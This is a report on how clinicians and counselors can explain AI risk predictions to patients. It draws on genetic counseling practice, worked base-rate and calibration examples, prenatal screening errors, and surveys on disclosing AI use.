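# Explaining AI Outputs to People Who Must Decide: Lessons from Genetic Counseling and Medical Risk Communication

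## People who explain AI outputs, and what genetic counselors do

AI models now estimate a patient's chance of illness, sort helpline callers by urgency and draft answers to medical questions. The person who has to act on such an output often has no training in medicine or statistics, so a professional usually explains it to them. This report calls the professional the explainer and the person who decides the listener. Doctors and nurses explain to patients, expert witnesses to jurors, and weather forecasters to emergency managers. Genetic counselors have done closely related work for decades. They explain uncertain test results in ways patients can use, and researchers have measured how well this works.

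In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 patients, 8 health professionals and a group of AI developers about a model that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of postpartum depression. They showed the patients and professionals a mock-up screen for Cynthia, a fictional woman who was 35 weeks pregnant. The tool recommends a mental health referral when the risk exceeds 30%, and the discussion focused on a score of 32%. One professional imagined a nurse seeing a risk that was above the threshold but not very high, and asking, "But what do I do with this information?" The nurse might call the obstetrician, the social worker or psychiatry, and the screen doesn't indicate which. One patient didn't understand why the threshold was set at 30%. The same patient imagined scoring 100, mistaking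 it for a passing grade, and then wondering why a doctor had come to talk and whether child protective services would take the baby.

This model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the health record (32 of them in the first version) and converts the sum into a probability, so a statistician could retrace every step. The first version also ranked patients well. When one patient developed depression and another did not, it gave the higher score to the one who did about 94 times in 100. But knowing how the model works and how well it ranks patients is not enough for the nurse to decide whether to call a patient at 32%, or to explain to a frightened patient what a high score means for her family.

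### From the model to the decision

Information can be lost when the explainer reads the model's output, when the explainer describes it to the listener, and when the listener uses it to make a decision.

A prediction often reaches the explainer without the context needed to interpret it. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) cites a system that predicted how likely patients were to drop out. Clinicians could not tell whether a probability was high or low because they did not know how the predictions were distributed across all patients. The data behind a prediction may also be out of date. A professional in the postpartum study said that busy hospitals rarely keep charts current, and expected people to ask where a prediction had come from.

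The person expected to explain an AI output may also be unprepared to do so. Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 20 developers of systems that infer mental states from phone and wearable sensors. Many saw clinicians as the gatekeepers who would judge the outputs and explain the reasoning to patients. Most of the patients Benda and colleagues interviewed also wanted clinicians to do this, but most of the health professionals did not feel qualified and asked how they would find the time. They also had little research to guide them. Walsh, McKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Risky business*, found only ten studies on communicating the results of predictive models to patients.

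The listener can also misunderstand. *From bedside to bench*, a paper on bringing clinical prediction models into practice, warns that both patients and professionals misread risk estimates. The patient with the pass mark read the number correctly but got its direction backwards, which nobody would notice without asking. A patient may also see a risk score in an online portal before anyone has explained it, because the 21st Century Cures Act requires American health organizations to give patients their electronic records without delay. One patient in the postpartum study assumed that whatever appeared in the portal was accurate for her.

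People can understand an AI output well and still not change their decisions because of it. In a randomized study using written patient cases, *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that a machine-learning estimate of the risk of death made clinicians' own prognoses more accurate but did not change their key decisions about referral to palliative care or planning for the end of life. The clinicians may have had sound reasons to leave those decisions unchanged.

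### Scores, categories and free text

What the explainer has to add depends on the form of the output. A probability or score looks the most exact, but people easily confuse what it measures. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* separates the output for one patient, and the model's confidence in it, from the model's performance over a whole group. A professional in the postpartum study would sensibly take a tool less seriously at 75% accuracy than at 90%, but that percentage describes the tool's record with many patients, while 32% describes Cynthia's chance of depression. An explainer who gives both figures has to say what each one is a percentage of.

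A category such as "moderate risk" spares the listener the number, but it also hides somebody's decision about where moderate begins. Two nearly identical patients can fall on opposite sides of that cutoff. Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, discuss the categories and instructions that AI systems give to people who report symptoms. They point out that "moderate risk" means little without clinical training, and that advice to seek urgent care within 24 hours often leaves people less certain. They propose that the software provide the "what" and the nurse explain the "so what" and "now what". They argue for this nursing role, but nobody has yet tested it in a trial.

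When a genetics laboratory finds a change in a gene, it classifies the change as harmless, harmful, or a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), meaning that nobody yet knows its effect on health. Daniel Riconda, a genetic counselor writing for patients, notes that AI helps laboratories search databases and published articles for evidence about such variants. So some genetic counselors already explain results that an AI model helped produce.

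Free text comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which compose answers in ordinary sentences. Unlike a score or a category, it already reads like an explanation. A single paragraph may contain a diagnosis, a reason and advice, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right, and usually no figure shows how reliable each one is. Riconda adds that the answer depends on how the user words the question. Luo and Lu grant that these models write readable plain-language material, but they warn that it can be inaccurate or oversimplified, and that readers may be assumed to understand it just because it is readable. Explaining free text therefore takes less translation and more checking than explaining a score or a category.

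### When nobody can say why

The postpartum model is open to inspection, but many others are opaque, which means the people who use them cannot follow how the model gets from input to output. The large neural networks that read medical images or generate text are usually opaque. A doctor who judges a patient to be at high risk can normally give reasons, such as earlier depression or a difficult birth. Someone explaining an opaque model's output can report how often the model has been right, on which patients its developers tested it and where it tends to fail, but often cannot say why it gave this answer about this patient.

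The loss seems smaller than one might expect, judging by what some clinicians ask for. *DR-LabStack* (2026), which describes a web system for predicting diabetic eye disease, recounts a study by Cai and colleagues of 21 pathologists who used an AI assistant for prostate cancer. The pathologists needed to know the model's general limitations and what its designers had built it to do, in addition to any explanation of individual decisions. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that an explanation is useful when it helps clinicians and patients see when to accept, question or disregard the AI's advice. A model's track record can do this without any account of its inner workings.

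Patients do want reasons, though. Those in the postpartum study generally asked to see every factor behind a score, including the ones they could not change. In a survey of patients, *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* found a stronger preference for rule-based risk calculators, whose results are easy to explain. A model's performance record helps patients judge how far to rely on a score, but it doesn't explain why they received that score. If the model is opaque, the honest course is to say that the reason is unknown, because inventing a plausible one would mislead patients about what anyone knows.

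### Where genetic counseling came from

Genetic counselors have long had to tell patients that a result is real but its meaning is uncertain. Their profession developed around the question of how to do this without taking over the patient's decision.

*Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* (Houtz and Mueller, 2025) traces genetic counseling to the 1940s, when a handful of heredity clinics and university departments began advising individual families. Eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children, had drawn on genetics for support and led to forced sterilization. In 1947 the geneticist Sheldon Reed introduced the term "genetic counseling" for a kind of social work "without eugenic connotations". He wanted to serve the family rather than society, which eugenicists had claimed to serve, and he took care to tell parents that they were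 not to blame for a child's condition. His break with eugenics was incomplete, since he still hoped that parents who knew their risk would avoid having disabled children. Sarah Lawrence College opened the first master's program in 1969, and genetic counseling became a separate profession.

Definitions of genetic counseling gradually shifted their focus from facts to people. In 1975 a committee of the American Society of Human Genetics defined it as a communication process that helps a family understand the medical facts, the role of heredity and the alternatives, and choose a course of action (quoted in *Genetic counseling*, a review of the field's development in Germany). In 2006 the National Society of Genetic Counselors, the American professional body, defined it more briefly as helping people "understand and adapt to" the medical, psychological and family implications of genetic contributions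 to disease. The society named three components: interpreting family and medical histories to assess risk, educating, and counseling to promote informed choices and adaptation. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Genetic Counseling* (Smerecnik, Mesters and colleagues, 2009) treats counseling as the core, with interpretation and education supporting it.

Counselors have not always worked that way. In 1979 Seymour Kessler described genetic counseling as a "kind of psychotherapeutic encounter", and in 1997 he contrasted two approaches to it. In the teaching approach, people come for information, and the counselor's job is to supply it clearly. In the counseling approach, they also come for support, relief from distress and a sense of control, so the counselor has to find out what each person needs, values and is inclined to do. Kessler thought the profession had favored teaching. Short appointments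 and the amount of material to cover also push counselors toward teaching.

The same contrast applies to Cynthia's screen. A good teacher would explain what 32% means and why the threshold is 30%. Even a flawless explanation could miss that the patient is silently afraid of losing her child and may refuse a referral for that reason alone. An explainer will learn this only by asking what the result means to the patient.

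### Nondirectiveness and the dispute over it

Genetic counseling's best-known norm is nondirectiveness, which means the counselor supports the person's own choice without steering it. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* (Eichinger, Elger and colleagues, 2024) dates the norm's establishment to the end of the 1960s in the United States and to the 1980s internationally. Nondirectiveness distanced genetics from eugenics and from paternalistic medicine. German and Swiss law still require it for prenatal tests and for tests that predict disease in healthy people.

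Critics doubt that anyone can practice nondirectiveness. Counselors have to choose which facts to present and how to word them, and wording alone can change a decision, which psychologists call a framing effect. The evidence supports the critics' doubt. Michie and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, analyzed transcripts of 131 consultations and found an average of 5.8 statements of advice and 5.8 evaluative statements in each. None of the 11 counselors described their own style as "not at all" directive, and half of the patients who faced a decision felt steered. Practitioners also disagree about what the norm requires. Among the 20 geneticists whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed, some took it to mean giving only neutral information, while others thought it allowed steering parents toward the right decision as long as nobody gave an order.

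A second criticism is that counselors should not want to be nondirective when one option is plainly better. The bioethicist and genetic counselor Leila Jamal, interviewed in NSGC's *Re-examining Nondirectiveness*, argues that counselors owe patients a clear account of the evidence and, when it favors one option, a recommendation that patients are free to reject. *Re-examining the Ethics of Genetic Counselling in the Genomic Era* (2020) likewise argues that the field should weigh autonomy against other principles and offer clear guidance. Several of the German and Swiss geneticists already do this. One of them could not in good conscience stay neutral about testing for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that may be treatable.

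The norm of nondirectiveness is strongest where no treatment depends on the answer and the patient alone will live with it. Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, is the standard example. Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, observed consultations with 15 healthy people at risk who were considering a test for it. The counselors practiced nondirectiveness by challenging people who said they wanted to know, and checking at a later appointment that they still did, without telling them what to decide.

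The two camps differ more in vocabulary than in substance. Both leave the final decision to the patient, and they disagree mostly about cases where the evidence favors one option. In those cases Jamal's position seems better, provided the listener can tell evidence from advice. That condition matters more with AI, because the output may already contain advice. The postpartum tool recommends referral above 30%, so a nurse who neutrally reads out the screen has passed on a recommendation without taking responsibility for it. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* describes how a shared decision can become compliance when the option an algorithm endorses looks like the only safe one and declining it feels morally risky. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* asks clinicians to separate the algorithm's estimate from their own final recommendation when they talk to patients.

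### What counts as success

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether patients felt steered. Michie and colleagues found no association between patients' satisfaction with the information they received and directiveness, whether patients reported it or raters counted it.

High trust is no better. The patient who believed whatever appeared in her portal trusted the model completely without grounds. Trust can also change without changing what patients intend to do. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, patients had less trust in clinicians who used AI for predictions but were just as likely to say they would follow the advice. Trust is also an unreliable sign of whether someone has been candid. Cannizzo, Newett and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *The relationship between uncertainty and trust in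 genomic medicine and research* that stating scientific uncertainty has no consistent effect on trust. The better aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the model is for each case.

Accurate understanding comes before that. Smerecnik and colleagues argue that people need a correct idea of their risk to decide and adapt, and counseling often makes that idea more accurate, though not for everyone. The remaining criterion is that the decision fits the listener's own values, so an explanation can't be judged by how many people do what the model recommends. If Cynthia understands that her risk is 32%, knows roughly how far to rely on that figure, and turns down the referral because she already has a therapist she likes, the explanation has worked.

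## Working out what the output means before explaining it

Before a nurse can explain Cynthia's 32% to her, the nurse has to know what the number measures and how well it applies to the women that clinic sees. Five questions cover most of this preparation:

1. What exactly did the model predict?
2. Over what period?
3. In whom did its developers, or anyone else, test it?
4. How common is the condition among people like this listener?
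5. What would each possible result change?

The order matters. Nobody can look up how common a condition is, for example, before settling which condition and which period they mean.

### What the model predicted, and in whom

A test can measure something slightly different from what its name suggests. Prenatal DNA screening, a blood test for pregnant women, is meant to find missing or extra chromosomes in the fetus. Laboratories analyze DNA fragments in the mother's blood, but the fragments used to assess the fetus come mainly from the placenta. In *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration warns that a test may accurately detect an abnormality in the placenta when the fetus is healthy.

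AI models raise the same problem. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a commercial AI system on about a million breast X-ray examinations from Norway's screening program. When they counted the highest-scoring 3% of examinations as positive, the system caught 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It caught only 19.0% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not detected them. It caught 67.0% of the two kinds combined. A vendor could truthfully advertise either 81.5% or 67.0%, depending on which cancers it counted.

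The period a risk covers matters just as much. *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* (Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues, 2024) lists the models that 22 English general practitioners said they used. They include QRISK, which predicts the risk of developing cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and QCancer, which estimates the chance that a patient has cancer. A 10% result from QRISK means a risk of roughly 1% per year, if the risk is spread evenly, while the same result from QCancer means that one in ten such patients may already have cancer.

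To answer the third question, the explainer needs to know who was in the test group, what equipment the testers used and which version of the model they tested. The version matters because software gets updated. In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) imagine an image that scores 3 before an update and 2 after it, and they doubt that radiologists would always know about the change.

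### The accuracy measures, with a worked example

Suppose a model checks 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have, so the base rate is 1%. The model's sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, is 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10 sick people and misses 1. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it does not flag, is also 90%, so it does not flag 891 of the 990 healthy people but wrongly flags the other 99.

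The model has flagged 108 people, and 9 of them have the disease. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 9 out of 108, or 8.3%. Its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who don't have it, is 891 out of 892, or 99.9%.

Many people expect the first of these figures to be 90%. But researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity by starting with people whose condition they already know and checking what the model does with them. The listener starts from the other end, with a result in hand and no knowledge of the condition. To get from one to the other, the explainer needs the base rate. The same model gives very different answers in a clinic where the disease is ten times as common:

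| | 10 sick per 1,000 | 100 sick per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 9 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 99 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 108 (8.3%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Sick people missed | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy people not flagged | 891 | 810 |
| Negative predictive value | 891 of 892 (99.9%) | 810 of 820 (98.8%) |

The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 people in each clinic correctly, so "90% accurate" is true, but that figure doesn't help a flagged person. In the first clinic, a model that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

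Bayes' rule gives the same result as the table for any base rate. With the vertical bar read as "given", it is:

P(sick | flagged) = P(flagged | sick) × P(sick) ÷ [P(flagged | sick) × P(sick) + P(flagged | healthy) × P(healthy)]

For the first clinic, this is 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or 8.3%. Explainers will make fewer mistakes if they calculate with counts of people, as above. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites estimates that about 4% of people solve such problems when given probabilities and about 24% when given counts.

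The calculation is quicker with odds. This model flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by nine. In the first clinic, the odds start at 10 to 990. After a flag they are 90 to 990, or 1 to 11, which means one flagged person in 12 has the disease. In the second clinic, the odds start at 100 to 900 and become 900 to 900, an even chance.

### Why a score of 0.9 may not be a 90% risk

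Many models produce a score, and someone then chooses the cutoff above which a person is flagged. Developers usually report how well the score separates sick people from healthy ones, which is called discrimination. The common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The postpartum depression model's 94 times in 100 is an AUROC. For the Norwegian mammograms, Hovda and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.921 when they included interval cancers, with individual screening centers ranging from 0.896 to 0.937.

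Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. If the developers divided every score by ten, the AUROC would stay the same, so even an excellent AUROC can't show that 0.9 means a 90% risk. A score of 0.9 means that only if the model is calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 people who score 0.9 have the condition. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of performance measures for clinical AI, warns that badly calibrated probabilities can create overconfidence and harm patients.

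A model that is well calibrated in one population can be far off in another. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on its training records, in which half the people are sick. Among people who score 0.9, nine are sick for every healthy person. Because the records contain equal numbers of sick and healthy people, a score of 0.9 must be nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy.

A clinic then uses the model on the 1,000 people in the worked example, where healthy people outnumber sick people 99 to 1. A score of 0.9 still multiplies the odds of being sick by nine, from 1:99 to 9:99, so the real risk is 8.3%. Where 100 people in 1,000 are sick, the same score means a 50% risk. The calculation assumes that sick people get similar scores in both places, and that healthy people do too. If they don't, the clinic has to check its own patients to find out what 0.9 means.

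Some scores are not probabilities. Bernstein and colleagues mention one mammography program that scores from 1 to 10 and another that gives percentages. The system tested in Norway gives each examination two scores from 0 to 1. One is used to identify examinations that are safe to call normal and the other to identify the most suspicious ones, so 0.9 on one scale may not mean the same as 0.9 on the other.

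Researchers can still give such scores a meaning by counting what happened to the people who received them. *A universal translator for AI scores* (Chung, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) did this for an open-source breast cancer model, using 130,712 mammograms, of which 907 were positive for cancer. With the cutoff at the low end of the scale, 99.3% of the flagged mammograms were false alarms, and even at the high end, 61% were. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) reports that slightly under 90% of mammograms in the top 5% of AI scores do not show cancer. A woman who hears that her mammogram is in the riskiest 5% could easily assume that she probably has cancer.

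### What went wrong with prenatal screening

In genetics, people have already confused a test's accuracy with the chance that a positive result is right. Laboratories marketed prenatal DNA screening as "reliable" and "highly accurate", which it is by the usual measures. *Importance of a detailed anomaly scan after a cfDNA test* (2023) cites a meta-analysis of screening for three trisomies, conditions in which the fetus has an extra copy of a chromosome. The test detected 98.8% of cases of trisomy 21 (Down syndrome) and trisomy 18, and every case of trisomy 13. It wrongly flagged only 0.04% to 0.07% of unaffected pregnancies. Yet the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that were correct, was 91.8% for trisomy 21, 65.8% for trisomy 18 and 37.2% for trisomy 13.

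A low base rate alone can produce a figure like the last one. If 3 fetuses in 10,000 have a condition, and a test finds all 3 but wrongly flags 5 others, then 5 of the 8 positive results are wrong, even though the test is wrong about only 5 pregnancies in 10,000.

Positive results are even less reliable for rarer conditions. For microdeletions, in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing, the FDA put the positive predictive value at about 2% to 30%. According to the medical news service MDedge, the *New York Times* had reported months before the FDA's warning that 85% of positive results for some conditions were wrong. The FDA knew of women who had ended pregnancies based on a screening result alone, and of other cases in which a follow-up test showed that the fetus was healthy despite a positive screening result. Negative results were much more reliable, with predictive values above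 99.9%.

An explainer can't rely on one memorized predictive value per condition, because the value varies from place to place. A nationwide Chinese study of nearly 2 million pregnancies, cited in *Cell-free DNA screening for trisomies 21, 18, and 13* (2025), found values of 70%, 47% and 22% for trisomies 21, 18 and 13. *Prenatal diagnostic outcomes and positive predictive values in 1,326 pregnancies* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 79%, 56% and 11% at a single Chinese hospital, although the last figure rests on only 8 confirmed cases.

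The predictive value also differs between patients at the same hospital. Du and colleagues found that 72% of positive results for trisomy 21 were correct among women under 35, and 88% among women 35 or older, who are more likely to carry an affected fetus. For trisomy 18, a positive result was correct 15% of the time when the ultrasound looked normal and 55% of the time when it showed one minor warning sign. The fourth question is about people like the listener because a national average leaves out what the doctor already knows about her.

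The reliability of a positive result also depends on its strength. The laboratories called a pregnancy high-risk when its Z-score, which measures how far the amount of DNA from a chromosome departs from normal, reached 3. Positive results for trisomy 21 were right 25% of the time when the Z-score was between 3 and 4, and 85% of the time when it was between 6 and 7. A woman with a score of 3.2 who heard only the hospital's overall figure of 79% would greatly overestimate the chance that her result was right. The same problem can arise with AI models that use a cutoff, because the positive predictive value is an average over everyone above the cutoff, and people who only just cross it usually have a lower risk than the average.

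### What each result would change

Whether a predictive value is good enough depends on what people will do with the result. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis of AI for detecting bleeding in the brain, puts the positive predictive value at 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients, so up to half of the alerts are false. That is tolerable when an alert only moves a scan up the queue, because a radiologist reads the scan next and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. It would be far too low to justify surgery, and the meta-analysis rules out basing treatment on the AI output alone.

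A positive prenatal screening result should lead to the offer of a diagnostic test such as amniocentesis, in which a doctor samples the fluid around the fetus. Amniocentesis carries a small risk of miscarriage, so some women will decline it. An explainer who has worked out this next step beforehand can present the screening result as a reason to consider the test, and the listener is less likely to mistake the result for a diagnosis.

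The explainer should think through both possible results in advance. In the worked example, a flag raises a person's estimated risk from 1% to 8.3%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. If the next step is a cheap and harmless blood test, the flag is a good reason to offer it. If the only available step is a risky operation, neither result would normally change the plan, and the explainer should question why anyone is running the model. Similarly, the GPs interviewed by Moriarty and colleagues were more likely to use a model that directly affected treatment. One described patients with high cholesterol who would have started a statin unnecessarily if QRISK had not put their risk at only 1%.

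### Professionals misread results too

Clinicians often get the base rate wrong before they see any test result. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) surveyed 414 doctors, whose median estimate of a described patient's chance of having breast cancer before any test was 10%. The evidence-based estimate was 0.2%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) found that primary care practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times, mostly because their starting estimates were too high.

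An error this large carries through to the result even if the doctor applies Bayes' rule perfectly. With the model from the worked example, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity, a doctor who starts from 10% will conclude that a flagged patient has a 50% chance of cancer. The correct starting figure of 0.2% gives a chance of under 2%, so the doctor could frighten the patient needlessly.

Others have a reasonable starting estimate but give it too little weight. Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, gave surgeons eight written scenarios. In one about the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, only 11% properly weighed a low initial probability against a positive CT scan. The same surgeons often did better in other scenarios, and 85% chose the fully Bayesian answer at least once. Most of them were experienced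 academics, and the wording of the answers may have hinted at the right one, so reasoning in ordinary practice is probably worse.

Some professionals treat a screening result as final. Chan, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Obstetrical provider knowledge and attitudes towards cell–free DNA screening*, asked Canadian clinicians what they would offer after a positive prenatal DNA screen. Six of the 31 GPs, but none of the 29 specialists in high-risk pregnancy, would have offered to end the pregnancy immediately, without a diagnostic test. The FDA later warned about this mistake. Only about 16% of the clinicians who received the survey answered it, so the proportions are rough.

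The layout and content of a report can make a large difference to how well professionals handle it. Eccles, Copson and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding of BRCA VUS genetic results by breast cancer specialists*, showed 155 British oncologists and breast surgeons two real laboratory reports. Each described a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) in BRCA2, a gene in which harmful changes greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. The first patient had a strong family history of the disease, and the laboratory advised against testing healthy relatives until it was clear whether the variant was harmful. The second patient had no family history, and the laboratory wrote that the variant's significance was unknown, without giving any guidance.

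For the first report, 94.2% of the specialists chose an appropriate way to tell the patient, 1.3% chose an inappropriate one, and 4.5% did not know. For the second, only 53.5% chose appropriately, 7.1% chose inappropriately, and 39.4% did not know. Ten specialists would have reassured the second patient that her cancer had no hereditary cause, although nobody knew whether that was true.

Guidance from the laboratory probably helped, but the two patients' family histories also differed, so the survey can't show how much. The scoring was also generous, because referring the patient to a genetics consultant counted as appropriate, and a specialist could choose that without understanding the report. Confidence was a poor guide to competence. Half of the surgeons said they fully understood what a VUS was, a higher share than among the oncologists, but 6 of the 38 surgeons chose an inappropriate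 response to the second report, compared with 5 of the 117 oncologists. With numbers this small, the difference in inappropriate responses may be due to chance.

Evidence about AI scores is thinner and comes mostly from interviews and reviews. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* reports that both clinicians and patients struggle to turn scores into something personally meaningful, and that many defer to a score because it looks mathematically precise. *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (2025) describes a tool that predicts whether an irregular heartbeat will return after treatment. One participant in that study did not know what to make of a score of 12, and the interviewers had to explain that real scores range from about 3 or 4 to somewhere between 80 and 92. Someone who doesn't know that range could find a 12 worrying, even though it is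 close to the lowest score anyone gets.

Radiologists may each interpret a score in their own way. Bernstein and colleagues expect that one radiologist will think a score of 2 calls for a biopsy while another waits for a 3, and that the same radiologist's threshold will change with experience. They propose printing two error rates beside each score: the share of false alarms among people with that score or higher, and the share of missed cases among people with a lower score. They also describe an experiment to test the idea, in which radiologists would read the same images twice, about a month apart, once with the error rates and once without. The experiment has not been run, so the benefit is plausible but untested.

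### When the documentation does not answer the questions

Vendors' documents often leave some of the five questions open. *An overview of current prenatal genetic screening and diagnosis guidelines* (2025) notes that clinicians have to reconcile the marketing of prenatal tests with evidence of how the tests perform. The explainer should first ask the vendor for whatever is missing: the outcome and period the model predicts, the version tested and the people it was tested on, the sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff in use, and any check of calibration. If the vendor can't or won't supply this information, independent researchers may have tested the product, as Hovda and colleagues did with the system used on the Norwegian mammograms. The explainer should check that they tested the version the clinic has.

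Official approval is a weaker substitute. The GPs in the study by Moriarty and colleagues usually didn't read the evidence behind a model, and relied on endorsement by the National Health Service or by NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines. That is sensible for a busy doctor deciding whether to use a model at all, but an endorsement doesn't supply the predictive value for a particular group of patients. Widespread use is an even weaker substitute, since clinicians were already using prenatal DNA screening widely when the FDA issued its warning, and the agency had not authorized any of the tests.

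If the vendor supplies only sensitivity and specificity, the explainer can combine them with a local base rate, as in the worked example. If the base rate is uncertain, it helps to do the calculation twice, with a low and a high estimate. Bernstein and colleagues caution that the answer may be wrong even with the right base rate, because a model's sensitivity and specificity can differ between the vendor's patients and the local ones. They recommend running the model on the hospital's own past cases with known outcomes and counting the errors at each score.

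This check is a job for the hospital, not for a nurse with a patient waiting. It also needs a lot of records when the disease is rare. A thousand records from the first clinic in the worked example would include only 10 sick people, and one more miss would cut the measured sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A smaller hospital can begin by following up only the people the model flags, as Du and colleagues did with women who had high-risk results. That is enough to calculate the positive predictive value, but not to count the sick people the model misses.

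Sometimes the patient is already in the room and none of this information exists. The explainer can then tell her that the model has flagged her, that nobody at the clinic knows how often such flags are right, and that a diagnostic test or a specialist could settle the matter. Quoting the raw score as if it were her risk would give her a number that nobody has checked.

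## Telling people that AI was used and who is responsible

After working out what Cynthia's 32% means, the nurse could present it as a clinical estimate or tell her that a computer program produced it. Most patients want to know about the program. Telling them can reduce their trust in the clinician, though how much depends on what the AI did and when the clinician looked at its output.

### Whether patients want to know

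In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked 3,488 adults about AI in their own care. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them when AI is used. The physician Sam Ashoo (2026) reports in *Disclosure Without Control* that 16% of those polled said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% thought none ever had, and 46% did not know.

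By contrast, more than 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) said they used AI professionally. Ashoo notes that this total includes 9% who were unsure which of the listed uses their practices had adopted. Part of the difference between doctors' and patients' answers arises because physicians mostly use AI to write documents and summarize research, which patients rarely see. But clinicians also seldom tell patients about AI. AARP, an organization for older Americans, found that only 9% of adults aged 50 and over said a provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care.

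*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports focus groups and interviews in which both patients and physicians were divided over whether patients should be told that AI was used. One patient didn't want an explanation and compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools a customer never asks about. Another wanted to know whenever AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

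A workable rule is to tell patients about AI when its output bears on a decision they are about to make, and to use a general notice for software that types up notes. By that rule, the nurse should tell Cynthia that AI was used, since the score is the reason for their conversation. The clinic should decide this in advance so that disclosure does not depend on who is on duty. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on language models in health care, likewise calls for disclosure to be "policy, not etiquette".

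Whether to tell the patient about the prediction at all is a separate and sometimes harder question. *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine* (Post, Badea and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that predict imminent death. It argues that the duty to tell a patient is stronger when the prediction is accurate and the condition is preventable or treatable, and less clear when the prediction is imprecise or nobody can act on it. Postpartum depression is treatable, so Cynthia's case is one of the easier ones.

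### How comfortable patients are with AI

Polls seem to contradict each other on how comfortable Americans are with AI in their health care. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which only about a quarter of American adults were comfortable with providers using AI. A Gallup poll from November 2026 seems far more favorable. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that most Americans accept AI input on their care as long as humans oversee it. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) adds that providers underestimate how open patients are to it.

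The oversight condition probably explains part of the difference, because it appears wherever researchers ask about it. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that people would accept AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis but generally wanted a human to review the results. Even so, 47% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and 10% expected AI to improve it. In interviews that the medical reference service epocrates summarized in August 2026, participants also wanted the clinician to remain the main provider of care.

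Openness to AI may also be falling. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) cites an Ohio State University survey in which 42% of respondents were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. According to HealthDay, the 2026 survey covered 1,007 people, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

These averages are a poor guide to what any one patient thinks. Handler and colleagues found that 44% of respondents were neutral about physicians using AI for a second opinion. Among people who had used AI for health care, 36.6% highly trusted its reading of lab tests and scans, compared with 10.4% of those who had not. College graduates favored AI second opinions more often than people without a high school diploma (46.3% against 14.6%). The survey can't show whether using AI creates trust or trust leads people to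 use it. Some patients may need persuading that the output deserves any attention, and others may need warning about its errors. An explainer can find out which by asking what the patient already thinks of such programs.

### What disclosure costs the clinician

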